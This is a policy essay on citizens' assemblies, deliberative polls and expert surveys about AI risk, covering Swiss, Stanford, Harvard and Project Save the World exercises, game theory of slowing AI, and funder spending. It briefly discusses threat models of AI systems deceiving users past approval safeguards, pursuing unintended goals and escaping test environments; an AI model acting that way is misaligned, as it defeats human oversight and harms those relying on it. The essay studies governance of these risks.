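Members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start, and the difference was statistically significant. The choice of speakers probably doesn't explain this, since Stanford's forums on AI had other speakers and the same result. In all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025 reported in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), a larger share of participants thought AI had a positive effect on their lives after deliberating than before. The rise ranged from 1 point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. Learning what AI can do may have this effect almost anywhere, or people may think better of a subject after a pleasant and well-run event. Neither possibility accounts for the missing proposal, because someone can like AI more and still fear losing control of it. The members who had warmed to AI also asked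 for limits on its autonomy in the preamble.

The national remit could also have mattered. Members were writing for Swiss politicians, while companies in the United States and China build the most capable systems. But members also asked for both national and international protection of copyright, and they listed neutrality and diplomacy among the values that Swiss AI policy should respect. They could as easily have asked their government to host talks on a treaty. Many survey respondents did see dangerous AI as a matter for Swiss policy. When the organisers asked them to choose up to two priorities for that policy, 40 per cent chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, compared with 41 per cent for ethics and transparency and 68 per cent for data protection.

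The remaining possibility is that loss of control dropped out when members reduced eight groups of issues to five. They may have set it aside or merged it into responsible use, where scams and data protection then overshadowed it. The limit of five meant leaving something out, but it does not explain why members dropped loss of control and kept work. In the question about policy priorities, protecting workers had attracted only 9 per cent of the choices, against 21 per cent for uncontrolled AI.

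A simpler reason may be that members knew what governments do about unemployment. They pay for retraining, adjust insurance and raise levies, and the assembly proposed all of these. Members had no such familiar list for an AI system that nobody can control, and on the last day they had to produce concrete measures within hours. Together with the choice of speakers, this seems the best explanation, but it is still a guess. If the organisers published the eight original groups of issues, readers could at least see whether loss of control was ever among them. A better test would be to run the assembly again with two more speakers, one who explained what governments could do about the danger, such as requiring tests or limiting what AI may do without permission, and one who thought the danger was imaginary.

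### A national poll on a Colorado law

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll that started from a 2024 Colorado law, one of the first broad American laws on AI. The participants were 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the law dealt with algorithms that predict and decide, such as software that sorts job applications, not generative AI such as chatbots. Participants discussed the use of these algorithms in workplaces, healthcare and housing, the rights of consumers, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use the software.

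The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would require developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to the bill's summary. Developers would also have to publish a statement listing the high-risk systems they offered and explaining how they managed the risk, according to a summary by the New Mexico Legislature. Businesses that used the systems would need a programme for finding and reducing foreseeable discrimination.

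The lab also surveyed control groups who did not deliberate, 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. In a hypothetical example, support for a rule rises from 40 to 52 per cent among participants, and from 40 to 45 per cent in the control group over the same weeks. News coverage or some other outside event has probably moved both groups by about 5 points, so deliberation accounts for only about 7 points of the participants' rise. The Swiss assembly had no control group, so this correction cannot be made to its members' changes of opinion. The Colorado sample had only 52 people. Even if it was perfectly random, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, compared with 7 points for the national sample.

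Participants' votes could provide very little evidence of their views on catastrophe, however they voted. Unfair hiring software resembles the invented hazard A, which harms a modest number of people every year, and people can decide whether an employer should explain a rejection without having a view on rare disasters. The format, with its random sample, competing experts and control group, would suit a harder subject, such as losing control of AI. It would be a good way to measure whether people change their minds about that risk after hearing both sides.

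The poll's specific questions also soon became outdated. In December 2025 a presidential order criticised state laws of this kind, and a federal lawsuit later challenged Colorado's on constitutional grounds. Because the state was already likely to replace the law, the court paused enforcement without ruling on the merits, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The governor then signed a softer version. From January 2027, companies and agencies must tell people who apply for jobs, college places or bank loans if AI will help to assess them, according to Klamann's *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination*. A panel that judges the clauses of one bill gives lawmakers advice they can use at once, but the advice may be out of date within a year. The Swiss members' broader demands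 should last longer, but a government can much more easily agree with them without acting on them.

The lab did try to reach legislators. In December 2025 it co-hosted a symposium in Washington on public attitudes to AI. Fifty people attended, including two members of Congress. The Hoover Institution, another co-host, describes discussions of hiring, jobs, schools and public services, all near-term subjects like those in the poll.

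### How far to trust an AI agent

In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to deliberate online about AI agents. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part as partners. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of them also answered participants' questions.

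Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk work but wary of letting them handle medical or financial matters. They were more open to the riskier tasks if there was a safeguard, such as privacy protection or a rule that the agent must get their approval before completing an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and they preferred an agent that asked about their culture's norms to one that guessed from their language or location.

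The Collective Intelligence Project, one of the forum's non-profit partners, had hoped for answers to broader questions than those that guided the forum. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* asks how much leeway agents should have when they act for somebody, and how to weigh convenience and speed against oversight. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value. Both sets of questions assume that companies will build agents and that people will use them.

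The demand for final approval is still relevant to loss of control because it shows that people want to be able to stop an agent before it does something serious. But approval protects a user only if the agent asks honestly and the user understands what it is about to do. Those who fear an AI takeover expect one or both of these conditions to fail. A participant's satisfaction with an approval button for bank transfers therefore does not show whether the button would be enough for a system that could deceive its user.

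### AI glasses, before and after

In the same month, Meta and the Stanford lab held a companion forum with 319 Americans on glasses with a built-in AI assistant. The lab's report gives levels of support and opposition before and after deliberation on a small question about machine autonomy, whether the glasses should decide for themselves when to record.

| Proposal | Support before (%) | Support after (%) | Opposition before (%) | Opposition after (%) |
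|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always watch and decide when to record | 18.2 | 16.0 | 54.7 | 72.7 |
| The glasses choose what to record but ask first | 41.3 | 46.0 | 29.4 | 32.9 |
| The wearer controls when they watch and record | 72.5 | 85.5 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| The AI assistant decides how people use them in public | 21.5 | 19.6 | 60.1 | 65.5 |
| Governments decide how people use them in public | 31.6 | 38.9 | 48.8 | 46.4 |
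| No rules for using them in public | 35.8 | 24.3 | 47.9 | 64.5 |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7 | 80.4 | 20.6 | 8.5 |

Opposition to glasses that record without being told to rose by 18 points. Participants mainly argued that such glasses would film bystanders without their consent, and that hackers or companies might misuse the footage. Participants took the arguments in favor seriously, but these had less effect. Some liked the idea of glasses that started recording in an emergency. Others pointed out that a blind person would not want to grant permission every time the glasses described a room.

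The lab then asked the same question about a future ten years away, when AI glasses would be common. Many participants expected the technology to manage its own decisions better by then, and some said they would accept this if they could change the settings. They also raised a new objection, that people might lose their independence and their ability to think critically. After deliberation, 71 per cent opposed glasses that decided alone, almost the same share as for the present day. The Swiss members also worried about dependency. Lay panels appear to think of losing control to AI most readily as dependency, whoever sets the agenda.

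Some of these percentages exaggerate how much people changed their minds. The share with no opinion on glasses that ask before they record fell from 15 per cent at the start to 4 per cent at the end. Support and opposition therefore both rose, while the average rating hardly moved, from 5.57 to 5.61 on a ten-point scale. A similar fall may explain part of the rise in favourable views of AI among Americans in 2025, from 38 to 47 per cent. The changes in the first and third rows are too large to be due to chance, and so is the turn against having no rules. The shifts on governments and on the AI assistant could easily be noise.

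This forum also had a control group, which closely resembled the participants in age, sex, education and place of residence. But the lab's report compares the two groups' opinions only before the event, so the table shows how participants' opinions changed but does not prove that deliberation caused the changes.

The quiz results may be the most useful finding for anyone planning a panel on catastrophic risk. The share of participants who could correctly describe frontier AI rose from 51 to 79 per cent, and the share who knew what it means for a language model to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as facts) rose from 38 to 55 per cent. Participants learned far less about how the systems work. Only 13 per cent could identify the kind of data that language models use, about the same as before, and 47 per cent knew how AI models learn, up from 40. Much of the case for worrying about loss of control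 depends on how models learn, because developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and training can produce behaviour they did not intend. A panel would struggle to judge whether that worry is sound if fewer than half its members understood this by the end.

Stanford's online platform also used AI to do some of the work that facilitators did in Switzerland. It managed the speaking order, encouraged quiet participants and kept groups to the agenda. In addition, 57 per cent of participants had asked questions of a chatbot that could answer only from the briefing materials. One in five agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The Swiss members chose to deliberate without AI. The difference is probably minor when the topic is smart glasses, but critics would have an obvious objection to an AI moderator in a discussion of whether AI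 might one day escape human control, even if the moderator worked flawlessly.

### Other exercises on AI

Stanford's lab has held further deliberations on AI, including one in Taiwan on using AI to protect the integrity of information. At a forum in 2023, the lab and Meta asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should interact with people, according to Stanford CDDRL, the university's centre for research on democracy. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists no event on AI-enabled weapons or on loss of control. This is unsurprising, since most of the partners are companies seeking advice about products.

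California took a much more open approach in 2026, inviting every resident to give views on AI through its online programme, Engaged California. It published the results in October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support. People wanted to hold AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, to protect residents and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and to set rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The first and third themes could cover catastrophic risks, but the examples quoted from participants concern data centres, tests for bias and independent research on models. State policy already addresses catastrophic risks, since SB 53 requires developers of frontier AI to publish how they deal with them. Because the participants volunteered, their priorities may differ from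 those of a group chosen by lottery.

The clearest evidence on weapons comes from a 2025 University of Maryland survey that presented a sample of Americans with arguments about AI policy. Respondents found the argument that regulation could hold back innovation fairly persuasive, but majorities of both Republicans and Democrats still favoured all five proposals for domestic regulation. The university's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities in both parties also supported an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents did not discuss the treaty with one another, and an autonomous weapon would not necessarily kill millions. But when researchers asked about weapons and offered a specific remedy to accept or reject, respondents gave a clear answer on an international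 danger. This weakens the idea that ordinary people have nothing to say about AI beyond their jobs and privacy.

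## AI extinction as the question: two small trials and a proposed global assembly

On 11 March 2026, the audience at a Harvard University book talk took the same survey before and after an hour of argument about the chance that AI would destroy or permanently disempower humanity. The speaker was Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. None of the panels on AI in 2023 and 2025 had asked members to estimate the probability of either outcome.

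### An hour at Harvard

Soares summarised the book's case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counter-arguments for 35 minutes. One counter-argument was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore interpret human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Soares also co-wrote the book. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. A respondent who expected governments to step in could therefore give a high figure and still be hopeful. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

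The median estimate rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent after it, which makes the change look larger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of "40 to 60" and "60 to 80", so the median could only stay the same or jump to another midpoint. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times.

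Newcomers to the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate (%) | Lowered it (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

These groups had started with similar estimates, so the event itself seems to have made them diverge. People who already knew the argument had presumably taken it into account. Newcomers had not heard it before, and may also have been less able to spot its weak points. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the counter-arguments, but only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which could easily be chance. They also found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. They take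 this as a sign that these people had really updated their beliefs, but a good speaker with a bad argument might have the same effect.

After the event, 96 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, up from 93 per cent. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70 per cent had agreed with the same statement. People can easily agree with it because they don't have to say what should get less money or attention as a result.

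Everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, whereas a lay panel drawn by lottery would include people who would never go to one on this subject. Almost half of the respondents said they already knew a great deal about the argument or were experts on it. Before anyone had spoken, their median answer was 50 per cent, ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question that did not assume unimpeded development. No opponent of the book had equal time, the audience did not discuss the matter in small groups, and there was no control group. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. If a sceptic had given the talk, the newcomers might well have moved the other way.

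### Five weeks with Project Save the World

Members of Project Save the World, a group that produces talks and podcasts on global dangers, had spent longer on the question in late 2025. For their AI Risk Inquiry, they read articles and watched videos at home, then met online weekly for five weeks. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a transcript of the last session. Fifteen people had paid to register, and eight took part in that session. They included a Russian interpreter living in Poland, a Californian specialist in wild cat behaviour and an Indian engineer who had walked across 51 countries to promote peace.

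Peace Magazine calls the session a good example of how citizens' assemblies work, but acknowledges that the organisers could not choose members by lottery. The session was closer to a serious reading group, although its members did argue with one another, which the Harvard audience had no chance to do.

All eight thought AI could seriously threaten humanity, although two stressed that this depended on its design or use. One reasoned that even a 2 or 5 per cent risk would be unacceptable. Another replied that nobody could define the danger well enough to evaluate it. The 2 and 5 per cent figures were the only probabilities anyone mentioned in the session.

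They disagreed much more about whether to pause AI development. Rose Dyson, a Canadian scholar, did not believe the group's other recommendations could work without a pause. Konstantin Samoilov, a former energy executive, called a pause useless because demand was so great that "bad guys" would carry on in secret. Brian von Herzen, a climate scientist, doubted that Chinese companies would stop. Nitin Sonawane, the Indian engineer, was more worried about controlling America.

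The group then appointed a committee to write up its conclusions. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) lists nine, which the group adopted by consensus. Several cover energy, jobs and deceptive content. On advanced AI, the group concluded that:

- Developers should design AI to put human well-being first.
- A pause until they can do so would be ideal, but is unrealistic for practical and economic reasons.
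- Governments need global rules, with monitoring and penalties, starting from a proposed set of "red lines" that no developer may cross.
- A permanent Global Citizens AI Assembly, with members chosen by lottery, should prescribe solutions and check that companies and states obey the rules.

The group could not agree on open weights, the release of a model's internal numbers so that anyone can run it. Some members thought this would spread power more widely, while others feared it would help people make dangerous viruses.

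The design recommendation combines two ideas that conflict. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, hopes that developers can give AI something like a maternal instinct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, wants machines that keep deferring to what people prefer. But a mother often overrules her child for its own good, and Russell's machine is never supposed to overrule people. The recommendation cites both ideas with approval and leaves the conflict unresolved. Specialists have not resolved it either, so it is not surprising that eight people could not do so in five weeks.

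The case against a pause is also weaker than the recommendation suggests. One of the members' main objections was that nobody could detect secret AI development, but von Herzen later pointed out that large data centres give off enough heat for satellites to detect. Satellite monitoring would not find every violation or make any government want to pause, but it partly answers the objection.

The moderator, Metta Spencer, proposed the global assembly, a body of 300 or 400 people, available by video all year, whose approval a company would need before doing anything potentially threatening with AI. Spencer added that a moderator should not be putting this forward. Several members agreed with the idea at once, and it became the eighth recommendation. They may well have supported it on its merits, but the episode shows how an organiser can shape a panel's conclusions without meaning to manipulate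 anyone.

The members proposed remedies for loss of control, which the Swiss assembly had not done directly. They had studied Hinton, Russell and others who take the danger seriously, which fits the idea that panels propose remedies for the dangers their speakers explain. But the members had paid to join an inquiry into AI risk, so they were likely to recommend something anyway.

### The argument from the stag hunt

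The political theorist Hélène Landemore, the writer Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, later Taiwan's cyber ambassador, called for a global assembly on AI in a 2023 *Fortune* article, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, though Spencer had not heard of anyone else proposing one. By September 2026, Landemore and Tang had proposed a more specific purpose for it. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that an assembly representing humanity's diversity could help rival companies and countries to slow down together.

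Landemore and Tang were writing less than two weeks after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to slow the pace of frontier AI until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, though Stokel-Walker notes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that they did not help work out the details. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement on the risk that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. Landemore and Tang describe the statement as a call for an international slowdown, but it is a little milder than that, since the employees asked the American government to help develop the tools a slowdown would need.

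Landemore and Tang see a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The larger race gives companies an excuse for their own, because they can answer any proposed regulation by warning that China will win. Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma most people describe, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a party of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare.

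The table applies this to two countries with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff, and the second is country B's.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B slows down, A gets 10 by slowing down and 7 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by slowing down and 4 by racing. So each country wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Slowing down is better for A on average if A thinks the chance that B will slow down is above 4 in 7, or about 57 per cent. Below that, A will race even though it would prefer both to slow down.

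A stag hunt therefore calls for reassurance more than force. Landemore and Tang say this requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which would help with verification. But the labs engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival lab has little reason to rely on them, and a rival government has even less. A citizens' assembly independent of labs and governments could be that witness.

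This argument depends on racing alone being worth 7. If it were worth 12, A would do better by racing whatever B did, since 12 beats 10 and 4 beats 0, and the same would be true for B. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a trustworthy witness could make it worse, because a country that knew its rival had slowed down would see a chance to pull ahead. President Trump seems to see the race this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and reports that his administration rejected calls for a slowdown.

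Which game the countries are playing depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a lead is worth 20 to a country if it keeps control of its AI and nothing otherwise, while a shared slowdown is safe and worth 10. Racing ahead alone is then worth less than the slowdown only if the chance of losing control is over 50 per cent. Somebody who accepted the Harvard audience's final median of 70 per cent would see a stag hunt, while somebody who accepted the researchers' 5 per cent would value racing ahead at 19 and see a prisoner's dilemma. These payoffs are invented, and others would give a different threshold. Whatever the threshold, a witness can reassure governments that already fear AI more than losing the race, but is much less useful to those that do not.

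### Who would choose the members and act on the answer

An assembly needs somebody to pay for it, draw the names, write the question and invite the speakers. Landemore went into these matters in August 2026 in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which sets out a related plan for a global constitution for AI. That plan has three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots, which reach around a billion people each month, to ask the public what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft within months.
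2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold their own citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and send the results to a global assembly that can accept, amend or replace the earlier text.

The companies would therefore ask the first questions. Public authorities would have to provide money, official standing and a commitment to act on the results. Landemore considers the United Nations the natural convener of the final assembly and relies on it to ensure that the companies do not end up owning the process they started.

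This shows how hard it would be to create an independent witness of the kind that Landemore and Tang proposed a month later, though it is not a design for theirs. The members of the United Nations are national governments, including the two whose rivalry the witness would have to calm. A UN assembly would be independent of them only if they agreed to let somebody else choose the evidence and speakers. Spencer suggested that Bill Gates or Mark Zuckerberg could pay instead, but Zuckerberg runs Meta, one of the companies the assembly would have to watch.

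The companies' role in the first stage raises a similar problem. Landemore concedes that chatbot users are not a cross-section of humanity and that the models' own values could distort their summaries of what people want. Using several models together would leave a fuller record of their disagreements, but a handful of companies would still control all the models. Landemore replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations built on these texts and corrected them. But some of those corrections took more than a century, and Landemore proposes starting with chatbots because there may be very little time.

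The worry about speed is still reasonable. Dryzek and colleagues' proposed global assembly on genome editing was due to meet in 2021 and apparently never has. Frontier AI changes a good deal in five months, let alone five years. A quick draft that the slower stages can replace is a sensible hedge against delay, provided companies and governments treat it as a draft.

Nobody would have to act on the assembly's answer. Landemore compares the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments have cited for decades. States that refused to take part would risk exclusion from joint safety research and from deals on chips and computing power. This threat is weakest against the countries that matter most, because the United States already decides who may buy many of the best chips and China is building its own. Voters may have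 more influence over their governments, at least in America. Hendrix found five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly's reasons might help politicians turn that general unease into a specific demand.

### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international decisions on AI by attaching lay panels to existing institutions. Such panels could advise two bodies that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The campaign launched a white paper in the summer of 2026, and at the end of July it published recommendations for including citizens in the next Global Dialogue. In September it was holding workshops, in San Francisco and elsewhere,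 to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the organisers of the Global Citizens' Assembly.

Connected by Data, a campaign group that acts as its interim secretariat, had set out five main options two years earlier in *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024). They were an independent global assembly; "deliberative review", in which regional panels comment on scientific reports or send delegates to summits; dialogues spread around the world; a process that collects views with the help of technology; and adding AI to panels on other subjects. Deliberative review looks the most practical for catastrophic risk, because the panels would start from a published assessment of the danger and have an obvious audience for their answer. But they would be less independent, since members would be responding to an agenda that scientists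 and governments had already set.

The campaign's stated goals cover people's experiences of AI and sustainable development, and do not single out catastrophe. Some people who worry about extinction think this is dangerous. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* predicts that most assemblies outside America and Britain would dilute the subject of AI safety and make decision-makers take it less seriously. The Swiss result gives this prediction some support. But sponsors who hold assemblies only where they expect to like the answer are seeking an endorsement, and others would be right to discount it.

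### Questions for an assembly and questions for experts

Whether an assembly could do the job of a witness depends on exactly what it has to decide. In an essay on the same forum, Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, separates four tasks and assigns them as follows:

| Task | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Say what society values and how much risk it will accept | An assembly, in advance |
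| Find out what went wrong in a technical incident | Specialists |
| Respond to an emergency | Officials, within limits that an assembly helped to set beforehand |
| Judge whether institutions acted legitimately | An assembly, afterwards |

Xiyue gives three reasons for keeping assemblies out of the second task. Incidents need a fast response, diagnosing them takes specialised knowledge, and the details could be dangerous in the wrong hands. If a model has broken out of a test environment, for example, a full account of the escape might help somebody repeat it. These reasons don't imply that ordinary people can't understand the basics.

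The division is useful, but the first task is harder to separate from expertise than it looks. An assembly might decide that companies should stop training stronger models whenever the yearly chance of human extinction exceeds 1 in 10,000. Members can understand this choice, since with 8 billion people alive that limit allows up to 800,000 expected deaths a year. But if the assembly leaves estimating the chance to evaluators, and respectable evaluators differ as widely as the AI researchers and the Harvard audience did, whoever picks the evaluators decides whether training stops. The assembly would do better to choose the evaluators too, for instance by naming several teams with different views and saying what should happen when they disagree.

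An assembly acting as witness to a slowdown would mostly be doing the fourth task. Its members could not inspect a frontier model themselves, and governments would probably not let several hundred people from around the world read secret reports on the model's weaknesses. The members could still ask who appointed the evaluators, whether any company refused the evaluators access, and whether anyone altered the findings before publication. Lay people are well able to judge the answers. A government that suspected its rival of hiding a data centre would probably want its own intelligence agencies to look as well.

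This work would also last as long as the slowdown, whereas most assemblies report and then disband. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on such temporary bodies and too little on lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Project Save the World's recommendations partly address this problem by proposing a standing assembly whose members serve for two or three years and give several hours a week. Members would have time to learn the subject and notice when a company changed its story, but companies and governments would also have more time to lobby them.

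## How the panels compare with experts and longtermist funders

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI specialists about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-designed weapons. On average, the specialists put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24. No lay panel chosen by lottery appears to have given a probability for any of these risks.

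### What 272 experts expect

In late 2025, the researchers ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revised their own. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm by late 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

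The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. This threshold is low. Bostrom and Ćirković's is ten times higher for deaths and a hundred times higher for financial losses. Hurricane Katrina would qualify as a catastrophe because it cost more than $100 billion, and a cyber-attack on banks could qualify without killing anyone.

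| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (%) | With precautions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5 | 12 |
| Deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyber-attacks | 21.0 | 12 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0 | 11 |
| Misaligned AI, which pursues goals nobody intended | About 17 | 9 |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6 | 7 |

Even with precautions, all 24 risks stayed at 5 per cent or more, which is a reason to be wary of the scale. An expert with no idea what to expect might put 20 per cent on each of the five levels, and even a sceptic may be reluctant to give the highest level zero. People may also specialise in a danger because it alarms them. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief and say the figures agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, so the true figure could be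 2 per cent where the experts said 20.

Readers also can't simply combine the 18 figures, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon, for example, would fit both of the first two rows. If each catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. But if the same few events lay behind all 18 risks, the combined chance might be little higher than the largest single figure, about 21 per cent.

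The experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most, this time from the whole list rather than just their own fields. Their choices varied widely, and the most common, weapons and cyber-attacks, got only 27 per cent. Over-reliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Experts seem to share some of the lay panels' worry about dependency, even though they expect most other risks to do more damage.

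### Voters and forecasters

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compares how 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters rated 18 scenarios, including economic instability, terrorists with AI weapons and the collapse of civilisation. Voters thought the risks were both more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and a larger share of them wanted to slow AI development. Both groups considered existential scenarios less likely than economic or ethical ones but worse if they happened, so the voters evidently distinguished a risk's probability from its severity.

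These experts had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and only 120 of the 8,000 the researchers emailed took part. They build the technology, whereas Saeri and colleagues sought people who knew about particular risks. An organiser who invites "AI experts" to brief a panel could get quite different speakers depending on which group the organiser draws from.

Forecasts of extinction differ more widely still:

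- In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave an average chance of 14 per cent that the outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The figure appears in Longview Philanthropy's *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a page for donors.
- In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, put it at about 0.4 per cent.
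- In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent.

Some of the gap between 14 and 5 per cent arises because the first figure is a mean and the second is a median. If nine researchers say 5 per cent and the tenth says 95, the mean is 14 and the median is 5. A panel that heard only the mean would not learn that most of the researchers had given a much lower figure.

Members of the public have seldom given a probability, apart from self-selected groups such as the Harvard audience. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimates that 9 per cent of British adults report AI as a risk, compared with 58 per cent for climate change, 42 per cent for nuclear weapons and 37 per cent for pandemics. This need not conflict with the American result, because people may not think of AI when listing dangers but still rate it as serious when a researcher describes it.

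### What the funders pay for

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder that prioritises catastrophic risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It also supports global health and farm animal welfare, so it is not purely longtermist. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs funds of its own.

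The table gives their spending in millions of dollars. The first two rows come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Funder and area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: AI safety, security and training of specialists | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 expected |
| Coefficient Giving: biosecurity | 30 | 65 | Over 150 so far |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund: all areas | – | 34 | 20–40 planned |
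| Longview Philanthropy: AI | – | About 60 | About 350 |

The Longview figures are from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest whose numbers are often best guesses. Its 2026 figure assumes the second half of the year matches the first.

The growth in AI safety funding is recent. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) counted $196 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had made for potential risks from AI by December 2021. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, committed $352 million to AI safety. It attributes the increase mainly to the possibility that AI will transform the world within a few years. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

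Most of the grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* were also for work on AI. The fund recommended a total of about $2.3 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group. It recommended $30,000 for a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* lists its areas as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, with an emphasis on wars involving the United States, Russia and China.

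Longtermist funders have also supported work on the other technologies that lay panels discussed. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave Target Malaria a $17.5 million gene drive grant, which was meant to save people from malaria rather than to prevent a catastrophe. It has also paid for research on solar geoengineering, including modelling by scientists in developing countries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund opened a climate funding round of $2 million to $4 million in 2026. Its call for applications does not name solar geoengineering but includes the question of how to reverse the rise in temperature, so an applicant could presumably propose it.

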